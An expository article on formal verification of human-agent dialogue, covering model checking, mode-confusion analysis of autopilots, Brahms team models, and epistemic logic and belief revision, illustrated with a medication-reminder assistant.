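# Formal verification of human-agent interaction when beliefs, intentions and emotions change through dialogue

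## What formal verification needs from a system

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a stated property in every possible run, whereas testing checks only some runs. Engineers use formal verification on programs, computer hardware and communication protocols, where a fault may appear only under a rare combination of events. They also use it on machines that people operate, for instance to look for mode confusion, in which an operator is mistaken about which mode the automation is in.

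A harder case is a conversation between a person (the user) and software (the agent), such as a chatbot that answers health questions. The property to prove may then concern what the user believes, intends or feels, and any of these can change each time the agent says something. Whether the established methods extend to such properties depends on what they require of a system.

### Searching every run

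Formal verification of programs depends on mathematical logic (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009, *Model Checking*), so both the system and the property must be expressed mathematically. A transition system represents the system as a set of states, with rules that determine which states can follow a given state after a given action. Each state assigns a value to every variable in the model at one moment. The action space is the set of actions available to the parties. A trajectory, or run, is a sequence of states together with the actions that lead from each state to the next.

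A transition system has a set of states S, a set of initial states I within S, a set of actions A, and a set of permitted steps, each of the form "from s, action a leads to t". A state is reachable if some run from an initial state arrives at it. A program can find all reachable states by starting with I, adding every state that one step leads to from a state already found, and repeating until a round adds nothing new. This process must stop if S is finite. An invariant is a property that must hold in every reachable state, so the program can check one by searching the reachable states for a state that violates it.

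Model checking automates this kind of search. Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France founded the field independently in 1981. Clarke and colleagues describe it as an algorithmic way to determine whether an abstract model satisfies a formal specification. If the property fails, model checking also produces a counterexample, a run that shows the source of the failure. Clarke's *Model Checking – My 27-year Quest to Overcome the State Explosion Problem* restricts the technique to systems that have finitely many states or at least a finite-state abstraction, meaning a simpler model in which one state stands for many situations that differ only in detail.

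### A medication assistant in six states

Suppose an agent reminds a user to take a daily pill. The model has two variables. The dose is due, taken or missed, and the reminder is on or off, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 states. The designers want one invariant: no reminder is on once the dose is taken. Every run starts with the dose due and the reminder off, and there are four actions:

- *remind*: while a dose is due, the agent switches the reminder on;
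- *take*: the user takes a due dose;
- *close*: the time for a due dose runs out, the dose becomes missed, and the reminder stays as it was;
- *renew*: the next day begins, with a new dose due and the reminder off.

In a first draft of the rules, *take* changes only the dose. The invariant then fails in two steps. The agent reminds the user, and the user takes the pill, which leaves the system in the state "taken, on". This run is the counterexample, and the repair is to make *take* switch the reminder off as well. The corrected rules fit in a small table, where each cell gives the next state and a dash means the action is unavailable.

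| State | remind | take | close | renew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| due, off | due, on | taken, off | missed, off | – |
| due, on | – | taken, off | missed, on | – |
| taken, off | – | – | – | due, off |
| missed, off | – | – | – | due, off |
| missed, on | – | – | – | due, off |

Every run begins in the first row, and every cell leads to a state that also has a row, so no run can leave these five states. The sixth state, "taken, on", is not one of them, so the invariant holds. The table contains only eight transitions, yet the proof covers runs of any length, including infinite ones.

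An invariant is the simplest kind of temporal property, a property of how states follow one another. Temporal logics express such properties with operators like "always" and "eventually", and some also distinguish "on every run" from "on some run". In this example, from every reachable state, some run leads to the user taking a dose, because a missed dose is followed by a new one that the user can take. But on some runs the user never takes a dose, because the dose is due, then missed, then due again, in an endless loop.

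Nothing is wrong with the software in that loop. To rule out the loop, the designers would have to add an assumption about the human, for example, that a user who sees enough reminders will eventually take a pill. This assumption would be part of a user model, which represents the human in the formal model, including how the human's mental state changes.

A proof of this sort holds only for the model. If a real user takes a pill from a spare packet and tells nobody, the reminder keeps sounding after the dose, but the proof remains valid because the model contains no action "take unnoticed". In *Human-Robot Interaction in the Design and Verification of Robotic Systems*, Hendry (2025) makes the general point that proofs about robots that work with people rely on assumptions about human behaviour. Hendry adds that psychologists and human-factors engineers have the knowledge to judge such assumptions,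 but cannot reasonably be expected to have the expertise that existing tools require.

A property verified under one set of assumptions may need to be verified again when those assumptions change. *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, a case study of a home-assistant robot, refines its model of the robot's environment and verifies the same four sample properties for each refinement. An invariant still holds after a refinement that only removes possible runs, but it can fail if the refinement adds an action, such as the pill going unnoticed.

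### Adding the user's mind

The six states don't include people's reasons for skipping pills. The model can also include the user's belief that the drug is safe (yes, unsure, no), the intention to take it (present or absent) and the user's anxiety (low, moderate, high). The user's mental state is the values of these three variables at one moment. Adding them gives the model 6 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 108 states.

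A nested belief, which is a belief about what another party believes, may matter too. Reassurance from the agent will have little effect on a user who suspects that the agent believes the drug is dangerous. Adding a variable for what the user thinks the agent believes about the drug (safe, unsafe or no view) brings the total to 324.

A model checker can search all 324 states in a fraction of a second. Growth could become a problem later, because each new variable multiplies the number of states, an effect called state explosion. Twenty beliefs with three values each already allow 3²⁰ combinations, about 3.5 billion, and a realistic user surely has more than twenty beliefs. Clarke's title refers to a 27-year effort to overcome this problem. But the medication model runs into difficulty long before its size matters, because nobody knows the rules for how the added part changes.

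The rule for *take* was easy to write because taking a dose makes it taken by definition, and the engineers programmed how the reminder responds. It is harder to write a rule for how the agent's statement "Serious side effects are rare" changes the user's belief that the drug is safe. The belief has three possible values, so if the outcome depends only on what the user believed before, there are 3³ = 27 possible deterministic rules for this one sentence and this one belief. If the outcome also depends on anxiety, there are nine starting combinations and 3⁹ = 19,683 possible rules.

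Under one of these rules, the sentence moves every user a step closer to believing that the drug is safe, and users who already believe it stay there. Another rule is the same except that highly anxious users focus on the words "side effects" and move a step the other way. If the designers try to prove that the sentence never makes a user more doubtful about the drug, the first rule yields a proof and the second a counterexample. Both results are correct for their models, but the designers can't determine by computation alone which model describes their patients.

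The designers could allow any mental state to follow any other after each message, instead of choosing which changes are possible. Any property they prove then holds for every user the variables can describe. The reminder invariant still holds, because taking the dose switches the reminder off whatever the user's mental state. The property about doubt fails, because the model now permits the unwanted reaction. To restore it, the designers must exclude some reactions, and each exclusion is a claim about people that someone must justify.

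### Four assumptions behind a "fixed action space"

Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) describe the difficulty in general terms in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*. They acknowledge that formal methods have been useful for human-automation, human-robot and human-computer interaction, but argue that these methods "generally presuppose an observable task-oriented state space". The six-state assistant fits that description well, but the 324-state one does not.

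The sentence is weak evidence. It appears in a short paper from a conference track for blue-sky ideas, which cites seven works in support but does not survey what each of them models. The word "generally" also allows for exceptions. The paper mainly concerns the other party to the conversation, the agent that runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that generates text. Nieves and colleagues argue that such an agent keeps no explicit representation of beliefs, commitments or intentions that a verifier could depend on. They propose translating the dialogue into logical formulas and testing these for contradictions. They list how dialogue affects the user's beliefs, confidence and decisions as an open challenge, so applying the thesis to changing minds takes it somewhat further than they do.

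Brännström, the second of the three, nonetheless treated the problem at book length in a 2025 dissertation at Umeå University, *Formal Methods for Verification in Human-Agent Interaction*. Nieves supervised it, so the claim and the dissertation come from the same research group, which is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere as well.

Classical verification assumes known actions, an observable state, known transition rules and an agreed property. The loose complaint that it needs a fixed action space, which conversation lacks, conflates these four assumptions. They can fail separately and for different reasons. One may fail only because data is missing, while another would fail with any amount of data.

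A model must list the actions available to each party, but a speaker of English can produce an unlimited number of sentences. Modellers therefore sort sentences into a finite set of types. Nieves and colleagues use three types of move, which open a topic, assert an argument or close the dialogue. However, "serious side effects are rare" and "hardly anyone ends up in hospital" may then count as the same assertion, although a nervous user could take them very differently. Nieves and colleagues include a reliable mapping from real conversation to formal dialogue states among the unsolved problems.

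Still, the action space cannot be the whole problem. Limiting the agent to five canned messages and the user to pressing buttons would fix the action space completely, but the effect of those messages on the user's beliefs would remain as uncertain as before.

A model checker doesn't need to observe a state in order to check it, so it can run through levels of anxiety as easily as the settings of a reminder. Observation becomes necessary when someone wants to compare the model with real users, or when the agent must act differently depending on the state. *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues* (Brännström, Sakama and Nieves, 2025) builds this distinction into its formalism. A verifier has to infer the parties' beliefs from the arguments they put forward, because only the arguments are observable.

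Their worked example brings out how much that inference can carry. It models a real exchange between a chatbot and a man whom a court later sentenced to nine years for an attempted assassination of Queen Elizabeth II. The man opens by telling the chatbot that he thinks the killing is his purpose. Brännström and colleagues set his initial state to disbelief in that very statement, so their analysis classifies it as a lie. Perhaps he did disbelieve it. The quoted words are equally compatible with his having meant them, and on that reading the chatbot could not have moved him from disbelief to belief in his purpose, because he held the belief already. (Even the dose in the medication example is less visible than it looks. A sensor can register that the user opened the pillbox, which is not quite the same as swallowing the pill.)

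Even a designer who could observe the user's anxiety and beliefs perfectly at every moment would need transition rules to predict how the next sentence will change them. Brännström and colleagues stipulate these rules. Under one of their axioms, a person who believes a claim, believes that it supports a second claim, and believes in no attack on the second will believe the second at the next step. This rule is clear and easy to compute with, but whether anxious patients follow it is a question for experiment, and the answer may vary from patient to patient.

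Verification needs a property to check. Nobody is likely to dispute "no reminder once the dose is taken", but "the agent never raises the user's anxiety" is harder to defend, because the agent may have to warn the user that the drug is dangerous in combination with alcohol. If the property forbids only needless anxiety, the designers must define "needless" in a formula. Nieves and colleagues call the choice of properties challenging, since these must capture expectations of robustness, coherence and safety while remaining formally tractable. They list an inadequate or too restrictive specification among the possible causes of a failed check. Better measurements of anxiety would not settle what the specification should be, because the disagreement is over how much an agent may frighten someone for their own good.

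## Verifying human-machine interaction when the actions are fixed

The four assumptions hold best where a person works a machine through a few buttons and pedals. The designers know every action the controls allow, the machine's response follows from its program, and nobody disputes that a car should stop at a red light. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) reviews the research that verifies such machines, often together with their operators. The accidents that motivate this research include Three Mile Island and the deaths of patients treated with the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine.

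### Tasks, slips and a forgotten bank card

Some analyses leave out the person using the machine. Bolton and colleagues describe one in which researchers modelled an infusion pump, which feeds medicine into a patient's vein. They checked whether the top line of the pump's display shows one of three particular messages exactly when medicine is flowing. The check failed because pressing a function key could replace the message while the pump was still running. The model doesn't include a nurse, so it can't show that a nurse would be misled.

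A task model adds the operator's behavior to the analysis. Human-factors engineers already write such models when they design procedures and training. The engineers break each activity down into smaller activities and finally into single actions, and specify conditions for when each may begin. A program can translate this hierarchy into a transition system and combine it with models of the machine and its surroundings.

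Bolton and colleagues give the example of a car with cruise control on a highway where other traffic merges halfway along and a traffic light stands at the end. The driver's task model covers keeping a chosen speed, avoiding a merging car and responding to the light. The property is that the car never reaches the intersection on red without stopping. The model checker found a violation:

1. The driver reaches the chosen speed and switches on the cruise control.
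2. Another car merges, so the driver accelerates to get ahead of it and stays at the higher speed.
3. The driver responds to a red light by lifting the foot from the accelerator.
4. The car slows to the cruise speed, keeps to that speed and runs the light.

Nothing in the car is broken, and the task model allows everything the driver does. Most real drivers would presumably notice and brake, so the result is better read as a warning about the design than as a prediction.

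Operators also make mistakes, and a program can add these to a task model automatically. Suppose a task has ten actions, and the operator can perform each one correctly, omit it, repeat it or perform it too early. That gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 versions of the task. If the operator makes at most two mistakes, there are only 1 + (10 × 3) + (45 × 9) = 436. The methods in the review limit the number of mistakes in this way, and they exposed problems with a radiation therapy machine and with a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief. They don't model why the operator makes mistakes.

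Curzon and colleagues used a cognitive model to study how people use a cash machine. They gave the modelled user a main goal, getting cash, and secondary goals, such as getting the card back. One rule allowed the user to stop once the main goal was achieved. They used a theorem prover, a program that helps construct mathematical proofs, and found a run in which the user takes the cash and leaves without the card. They then changed the machine so that the user must take the card before the cash comes out, and proved that this change removes the problem.

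The method works about as well here as it can. The designers need to know only that people may leave once they have what they came for, not how often they forget their cards. Work in this tradition also takes some account of the mind. Other models include the effects of cognitive load, and one study of a vending machine includes rules for habituation, impatience and carefulness.

A plain task model assumes that the actions are known, the states are observable, the rules are given and the property to verify is agreed. A cognitive model makes the same assumptions, except that the states are observable, because nobody can see a user's goals. The modeller decides which goals the user can have and when the user adopts or abandons them.

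### A pilot and an autopilot that disagree

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes both the machine and the operator's mental model (their idea of how the machine works) as finite automata, which are transition systems with finitely many states. To look for mode confusion, a program runs the two side by side and searches for events that make them diverge.

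Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One captain was cleared to climb to 5,000 feet and hold there. Setting that altitude on the control panel armed a limit on the climb. Soon after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode for levelling off smoothly, and a tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the vertical speed. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. The captain remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm," and levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The limit had armed, but the autopilot had switched it off.

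In Rushby's model, slightly renamed here, the autopilot has two variables. Its pitch mode is climbing at a set rate, climbing at a set airspeed, levelling off or holding altitude. Its altitude limit is on or off. This makes 4 × 2 = 8 states, and six events can change them:

- *rate*, *airspeed* and *hold* are buttons that select a pitch mode and leave the limit as it was;
- *limit* is a button that turns the limit on if it was off, and off if it was on;
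- *near* means that the aircraft approaches the selected altitude: if the limit is on, the autopilot starts levelling off and turns the limit off;
- *arrive* means that the aircraft reaches the selected altitude: if it was levelling off or the limit was on, the autopilot now holds the altitude, with the limit off.

The pilot's automaton has a single variable, whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude. The *limit* button flips this expectation, and *arrive* resets it to "no". Nothing else affects it. In particular, *near* does nothing, because a pilot can fly well without thinking about how the autopilot levels off.

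The product of the two automata pairs each state of the autopilot with each state of the pilot, which gives 8 × 2 = 16 states. Every event moves both automata at once. The invariant is that the pilot and the autopilot agree, meaning that the expectation is "yes" exactly when the limit is on or the aircraft is levelling off. The search program, Murφ, found the following violation in 0.24 seconds.

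| Event | Pitch mode | Limit | Pilot expects a stop | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | set rate | off | no | yes |
| *limit* | set rate | on | yes | yes |
| *near* | levelling off | off | yes | yes |
| *rate* | set rate | off | yes | **no** |

After *near*, the limit is already off, but levelling off will still stop the climb, so the expectation is correct. The *rate* button then cancels the levelling off, so nothing is left to stop the climb, as happened to the captain.

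Leveson and Palmer had proposed a repair that keeps the limit on until the aircraft holds its altitude. When Rushby added the repair to the model, Murφ found a new disagreement, in which pressing *hold* turned the limit off without the pilot expecting it. After Rushby corrected that, Murφ found another, in which a pilot who presses *limit* again during levelling off thinks that this cancels the stop, but the aircraft levels off anyway. Rushby made the button inactive during levelling off, and Murφ then searched all seven reachable states without finding a disagreement. Leveson and Palmer had examined their specification by hand and had not reported the problem with *hold*, though they warned that their repair might have side effects.

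The expectation can also change because the pilot misremembers. Rushby modeled this with an event that can flip the expectation at any moment, and the disagreements returned in large numbers. He then added a cockpit light that is on exactly when the limit is on, and a rule that the pilot sets the expectation to match the light before pressing any button. Under that rule, the pilot and the autopilot agree after every action the pilot takes.

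So this model does contain a mental state that changes in response to information from the machine. The pilot looks at the light, understands it and believes it, so the pilot's mental state copies what the light shows. That rule is reasonable for a well-designed light, but it would be rash for the medication agent's sentence about rare side effects.

Rushby acknowledges that different pilots may have different mental models, "and we cannot know what they are". His defence is that he is looking for faults and does not claim to prove their absence. If one plausible pilot would be surprised, the designers have something to fix, whether or not any particular captain thinks that way. This is a good defence of using the method to find faults, but a proof that no user will ever be surprised would have to cover every user. The method therefore still relies on known actions and an agreed property,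 but does not require the pilot's mind to be observable. It relies on known transition rules in a weaker sense, because the autopilot's rules come from its design but the pilot's are a reasonable guess.

### Where the mental model comes from

Crow and colleagues proposed building mental models from questionnaires rather than guessing them, then refining and checking each model until it is the smallest one that causes no mode confusion. The final model can serve as a target for training or as a list of what the display must show. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) mentions this proposal and adds that extracting an accurate mental model from an operator remains difficult.

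Better questionnaires may not solve the problem. Bolton and colleagues cite the psychologist Donald Norman's observation that people's mental models are incomplete and unstable, lack firm boundaries and are hard to "run". An automaton has none of these faults, so a designer who writes a user's mental model as an automaton removes them before verification begins.

Some work allows for users whose knowledge is imperfect and changes over time. Javaux started with a model of everything a pilot needs to know about an autopilot and let the rarely used parts decay. The rule for the decay came from a psychological theory of implicit learning rather than being simply stipulated. The degraded knowledge led to mode confusion in rare operating conditions.

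*A Formal Approach to the Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction*, from the CMU SODA research group at Carnegie Mellon University, addresses vagueness instead. It investigates automata based on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 (not at all) and 1 (completely). For example, a pilot might expect to degree 0.7 that the aircraft will stop. That seems closer to how people think, but the modeller must also justify the choice of 0.7, how much a glance at the display changes it, and the degree below which the pilot no longer counts as expecting a stop.

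### Scripted beliefs in a home and a hospital

The pilot has one belief about one machine, but a model of a team needs many beliefs, including ones that people and machines pass on to each other. Fisher, Pearce and colleagues (2005), in *Towards the Verification of Human-Robot Teams*, proposed verifying such teams with Brahms, a language for simulating how people work, which NASA used to plan missions with astronauts and robots. They had already verified software agents with explicit beliefs and goals, and they hoped to describe simple human behaviour in the same terms.

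In Brahms, every party, human or machine, has a list of beliefs and two kinds of rule. A workframe starts an activity when the party holds certain beliefs. In one example from Fisher and colleagues, a member of the science team who believes that the rover is searching for ice and that it is in a crater starts the activity of finding water ice. A thoughtframe derives new beliefs from old ones. Brahms stores facts separately from beliefs, so a party's beliefs can be false.

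Stocker (2013), in *Towards the Formal Verification of Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork*, turned the proposal into a working tool by translating Brahms models into the input language of the model checker Spin. One case study closely resembles the medication assistant. Bob, who has dementia, lives with a helper robot and an "intelligent" house, and a care worker comes when called. The robot puts the medicine on Bob's tray and checks every hour whether he has taken it. After two reminders, it notifies the house, which informs the care worker.

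Spin searched about 34,000 to 138,000 states, depending on the property. Most of the properties held, including that the robot eventually warns Bob about a fire if he is still indoors. To check that the tool did not pass everything, Stocker designed one property to fail, and Spin found a run that violates it. The property that the care worker reaches Bob within two hours held only if the care worker's other duties took less than two hours. Knowing this could help whoever plans the care worker's day.

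The other case study models a hospital ward with five patients, two nurses, a doctor, a robot and digital assistants, and reached about 231,000 states. One property to verify was that an alarm for low water in a patient's jug never sounds. The check failed at first because the simulated patient didn't notice the robot taking the jug away to refill it and went on drinking. When the robot recorded the jug as full, the patient immediately overwrote this with the mistaken belief that it was nearly empty. After Stocker corrected this, the check failed again because the monitor could time only one empty jug at a time. The property held once each patient timed their own jug.

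Both errors were in the model of the ward, and no hospital had to change anything. Finding them was still worthwhile, but the case also shows how easily implausible human behaviour gets into a formal model. The patient's odd behaviour might well have stayed in the model if it had not happened to violate this property.

State explosion was an obstacle, though better engineering can evidently reduce it a great deal. Stocker modelled one patient as at risk of a heart attack and added moments at which it might happen. With three such moments, the computer ran out of memory. Much of the problem came from the translation, which created extra states to track loop counters and other bookkeeping. A later tool, which Rungta and Raimondi built for NASA from Stocker's description of Brahms, reduced the model of Bob's home to 511 states.

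This approach can do less about how the parties talk to each other. When one party tells another something in Brahms, the recipient's beliefs change to match, so Stocker describes communication as "little more than a belief update". The recipient cannot misunderstand the message or doubt the sender unless the modeller writes extra rules for it. Stocker also assumes that Bob, who has dementia, washes his hands once the house reminds him, and that the care worker always succeeds in giving him his medicine. Both assumptions are optimistic. Stocker concedes that people can behave irrationally, so nobody can guarantee that a model represents a person in a given situation. The aim is to check the team's procedures assuming that people act rationally.

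Rungta's study of Air France flight 447, carried out with the NASA tool, shows most clearly how much the results depend on that supposition. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice on its sensors had produced false airspeed readings. In the model, a pilot who notices that the two sensors disagree tries to estimate the true airspeed as aviation procedures prescribe. The model checker confirmed that the hardware failure did not make the crash inevitable, because the pilot had plenty of opportunities to recover. This result is informative about the aircraft, but it does not show whether a frightened and inexperienced pilot would take one of those opportunities, and the pilot of flight 447 did not.

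Three of the assumptions still hold in a Brahms model: the activities are on a list, the rules are in the program, and the properties are fairly uncontroversial. The observability assumption does not hold, because nobody could observe Bob's beliefs in a real home, but in the model they are ordinary variables that Spin can read.

### Distance, force and fatigue

Robots that share a space with people involve continuous quantities such as distance, speed and force, which are harder to model-check than a reminder that is either on or off. Bolton and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the available techniques could handle no more than about half a dozen continuous variables. Modellers can divide distance into "far", "near" and "touching" and still search every run, or they can give up exhaustive search.

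Statistical model checking simulates random runs and counts how many satisfy the property. A sample of ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent runs is enough to estimate the probability of success to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of a larger error. For an estimate to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, that is 18,445 runs. This number doesn't depend on how many states the model has, but a rare disaster may never appear in the sample. The method also requires a probability for everything the person might do, whereas an exhaustive search needs only a list of possibilities.

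Fatigue is a useful example of a human state that changes over time and isn't directly visible. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) cites research on estimating fatigue and on how workers tire and recover. As a simple illustration, suppose fatigue F rises from 0 towards 1 during work according to F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt), where t is the time in hours and λ depends on the worker. Suppose also that the robot must never hand over a heavy part when F exceeds 0.6, and that workers recover fully in a break every 90 minutes. A worker with λ = 0.5 would take 1 hour 50 minutes to reach 0.6, so the property holds, but it fails for a worker with λ = 0.7, who reaches 0.6 after 1 hour 19 minutes.

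This looks similar to the problem with the anxious patient, where two plausible rules gave opposite verdicts, but fatigue is easier to handle. Researchers can measure how quickly people tire, and designers can schedule breaks for the fastest-tiring worker they expect. Justifying the assumption that the rules are known is therefore mostly a matter of collecting data. There is no comparable scale on which a sentence about side effects moves all patients in the same direction.

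People also agree less than one might expect on which properties a machine should satisfy. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* gives the example of a rehabilitation robot that must keep a patient upright while helping as little as possible, because patients benefit from doing the work themselves. Designers can easily write "the patient never falls" as a formula, but "the robot never helps too much" is harder to formalize. Another of its examples is merging onto a busy highway, where the safest way is to wait until no other car is near, which may take all day.

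People also change as they get used to a machine. They cut corners, leave less room around obstacles and hand over more control as their trust grows. The article adds that the robot may be adapting at the same time, and that the two can push each other towards good or bad habits. A rule measured in the first week may therefore be wrong by the tenth, even though the set of possible actions is the same. There is also no typical human whose rule could represent everyone else's. The article advises stating the assumptions about people, so that designers can see when a guarantee stops applying and plan for those cases.

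Hendry developed a notation for this purpose, RoboScene, in the 2025 thesis on robots that work with people. It builds on sequence diagrams, which many engineers already know and which show the order in which parties exchange messages. Its users can record human-factors specialists' findings about how people behave, and can describe people with different traits separately. Each diagram has an exact meaning in tock-CSP, a formal language for interacting processes in which a special event marks the passing of time. This connects the diagram mathematically to a model of the robot's software. For example, a psychologist could use a diagram to state that cautious users hesitate before taking an object from the robot, if someone has established that they do.

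## Representing beliefs that each utterance can change

In the 324-state medication model, the modeller must write one rule for how each message changes the user's belief about the drug and another for how it changes what the user thinks the agent believes. Brahms avoids this work by copying beliefs from speaker to listener. Logicians have a more systematic method, which derives the new beliefs from what the parties believed before and what each noticed of the utterance.

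### Beliefs as sets of possible worlds

A possible world is a complete description of how things might be. If the only fact that matters is whether the drug is safe, there are two worlds, *safe* and *unsafe*. A party believes a claim if it is true in every world the party considers possible. A user who considers both worlds possible is unsure whether the drug is safe, and a user who considers only *safe* possible believes that it is.

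*Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* (Aucher and Bolander, 2013) gives the usual definition of an epistemic model, which consists of a finite set of worlds W, a valuation V that determines which facts hold in each world, and a relation Rᵢ for each party i. Here w Rᵢ v means that party i, in world w, considers world v possible. "Party i believes φ" is true in w if φ is true in every v with w Rᵢ v. The modeller marks one world as the actual one.

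Nested beliefs need no extra variables. To check whether the user believes that the agent believes the drug is safe, a program follows the user's links from the actual world, then the agent's links from each world it reaches, and checks that the drug is safe in every world it ends up in. Suppose the agent knows whether the drug is safe, so its only link from each world leads back to that world. An unsure user then believes that the agent knows, but doesn't know which answer the agent has.

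The modeller can add conditions on the links. If every world links to itself, nobody can believe anything false, and logicians speak of knowledge rather than belief. Under another condition, negative introspection, people who don't believe something are aware that they don't. Whichever conditions the modeller chooses, each party believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. A user who believes a medicine's leaflet therefore believes everything that follows from it, which is unrealistic.

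### A remark the user may have missed

In dynamic epistemic logic, each utterance or event transforms the model of who believes what. A public statement deletes every world where the statement is false. If the agent announces that the drug is safe and the user openly accepts this, only the world *safe* is left. The user now believes that the drug is safe, the agent believes that the user believes it, and so on to any depth.

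Deletion is too crude if the agent speaks through a loudspeaker and the user may be in another room. This case needs an event model, which lists the possible events, the condition under which each can happen, and which of them each party can tell apart. The two events here are *heard*, which can happen only if the drug is safe because this agent says only what is true, and *unheard*, which can happen whether or not the drug is safe. The user can tell them apart, but the agent can't.

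The updated model is a product of the old model and the event model. Its worlds are the pairs (w, e) in which world w meets the condition of event e. From (w, e), a party considers (v, f) possible exactly when it considered v possible from w and considers f possible from e. The facts in (w, e) are the same as in w, except for those that e changes.

| | *heard* | *unheard* |
|---|---|---|
| *safe* | the user believes the drug is safe | the user is unsure |
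| *unsafe* | impossible | the user is unsure |

There are now three worlds instead of two. If the user did hear the remark, the agent doesn't know that, because it can't rule out the pair (*safe*, *unheard*).

Each time the agent repeats the remark, every world in which the drug is safe splits in two, but the unsafe world has only one successor. After n remarks there are 2ⁿ + 1 worlds, or 1,048,577 after twenty remarks. Nearly all of them are redundant. A user who heard only the third remark is in the same position as one who heard only the fifth, because both believe that the drug is safe and the agent doesn't know that they believe it. Two worlds are bisimilar if the same facts hold in both and, for each party, every link from either world has a counterpart from the other that leads to a bisimilar world. Merging bisimilar worlds doesn't affect the truth of any statement about facts and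 beliefs. In this example, merging leaves three worlds, however often the agent repeats itself.

Merging worlds cannot stop the model from growing when each message adds a level of nesting. Suppose the agent sends its statement by text message, the user's phone confirms receipt, the agent confirms the confirmation, and so on, and any of these messages may get lost. After n messages the model is a chain of n + 2 worlds. The first is *unsafe*, the second is the world where the first message got lost, the third is the one where the second message got lost, and so on. The user can't tell the first world from the second, the agent can't tell the second from the third, and the two keep alternating along the chain. No two worlds merge, because each is a different number of steps from *unsafe*.

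Even a small, fixed set of actions can cause such growth. *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* (Bolander and Andersen, 2011) describes three colleagues who share a car, one of whom remembers that he left the lights on. He can tell one colleague, tell the other, or switch the lights off, and each colleague cannot distinguish two of these three actions. If he keeps telling them in turn, their knowledge about each other's knowledge becomes ever more deeply nested, so that one knows that the other knows that the first knows that the battery is flat. The models therefore have no maximum size, even after merging.

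Event models can also represent theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and emotions to someone else. In the Sally-Ann test, which Bolander and Andersen formalise, Ann moves a marble from a basket to a box while Sally is out of the room. A watching child has to work out what Sally thinks, and children under four tend to answer that Sally knows about the move. In the formal version, Sally's links connect the events "Ann moved the marble" and "Ann left it" because she can't tell which happened. After the update, the observer knows that Sally doesn't know where the marble is. In the usual version of the test, Sally wrongly believes that it's still in the basket, but Bolander and Andersen model her as unsure because they represent knowledge, which can't be false.

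### Users who change their minds

Suppose now that the drug is safe but the user is convinced that it isn't, so the user considers only the *unsafe* world possible. When the agent announces that the drug is safe, the update deletes that world and leaves the user with no possible worlds. By the definition of belief, the user then believes every claim, including both that the drug is safe and that it isn't.

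A finer event model would not solve this problem. Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, proves that a party who believes something about plain facts still believes it after any update that doesn't change those facts. This is because every world the party considers possible afterwards is a copy of one it considered possible before, with the same facts. Under these rules, people can learn more about the drug but cannot give up a belief they already hold about it.

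Belief revision fixes this by ranking worlds by plausibility instead of dividing them into possible and impossible. A person believes whatever is true in the most plausible worlds, and a new statement reorders the worlds without deleting any. There is more than one reasonable way to reorder them.

Two users, Anna and Ben, each have a rash and believe that the drug caused it and is unsafe. They rank the four possible worlds in the same order of plausibility. The agent then tells them that the drug is safe. Anna uses lexicographic revision, which moves all the worlds where the drug is safe above all the others. Ben uses natural revision, which moves only the most plausible of these worlds to the top and leaves the order of the rest unchanged.

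| Rank | Before | Anna afterwards | Ben afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe, rash from drug | safe, other cause | safe, other cause |
| 2 | unsafe, other cause | safe, rash from drug | unsafe, rash from drug |
| 3 | safe, other cause | unsafe, rash from drug | unsafe, other cause |
| 4 | safe, rash from drug | unsafe, other cause | safe, rash from drug |

Anna and Ben now have the same beliefs, that the drug is safe and the rash has some other cause. Then a pharmacist tells them that the drug caused the rash. For Anna, the most plausible world that fits this is one where the drug is safe, so she accepts the rash as harmless and keeps trusting the drug. For Ben, it is one where the drug is unsafe, so he stops taking it. An attempt to prove that the listener still believes the agent's reassurance after the pharmacist's remark would succeed for Anna and fail for Ben.

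A questionnaire about these users' beliefs after the first message would not have distinguished them. The designers would have had to ask a hypothetical question, such as whether the users would still consider the drug safe if it had caused the rash. Other users may disregard the agent altogether and keep their original ranking. Logic gives no reason to prefer one of these policies, so the transition rules are still unknown, although the designers have a clearer idea of what to ask. Formalisms that grade belief in arguments or assign probabilities to the user's beliefs also need an update rule.

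Designers of robots can choose how the robots update their beliefs. Briggs and Scheutz, in *Multi-modal Belief Updates in Multi-Robot Human-Robot Dialogue Interactions*, program a ground vehicle and a quadcopter to believe everything they can infer from what they hear and to delete any earlier belief that conflicts with it. In their demonstration, the quadcopter overhears the operator sending the vehicle to a location called alpha. The operator then orders the quadcopter to follow the vehicle and asks where it is going, and the quadcopter infers that it is going to alpha too. The robots look only one inference step ahead, so they don't believe every consequence of their beliefs, but they may also overlook a contradiction. Briggs and Scheutz assume that nobody lies. That is fair for a team with a common task, but it would be risky to assume that patients always believe the latest speaker.

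A model checker can handle belief revision for one user whose beliefs concern only the drug. Four worlds can be ranked in 75 ways, counting ties, and a program can try every policy of interest on all of them. The number of rankings becomes a practical obstacle as facts are added, because ten yes-or-no facts already give 1,024 worlds and more than 10²⁶⁰⁰ rankings.

### Searching every conversation

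Verification can check whether any conversation leads to a forbidden state of belief. Suppose a patient and a carer use the same assistant, and the designers want to rule out the situation where both know that a drug is dangerous with alcohol but neither believes that the other knows. Aucher and Bolander work through an example with this structure. If the assistant privately tells one and then the other, and each believes that the other was told nothing, this situation arises, so the search finds it after two steps.

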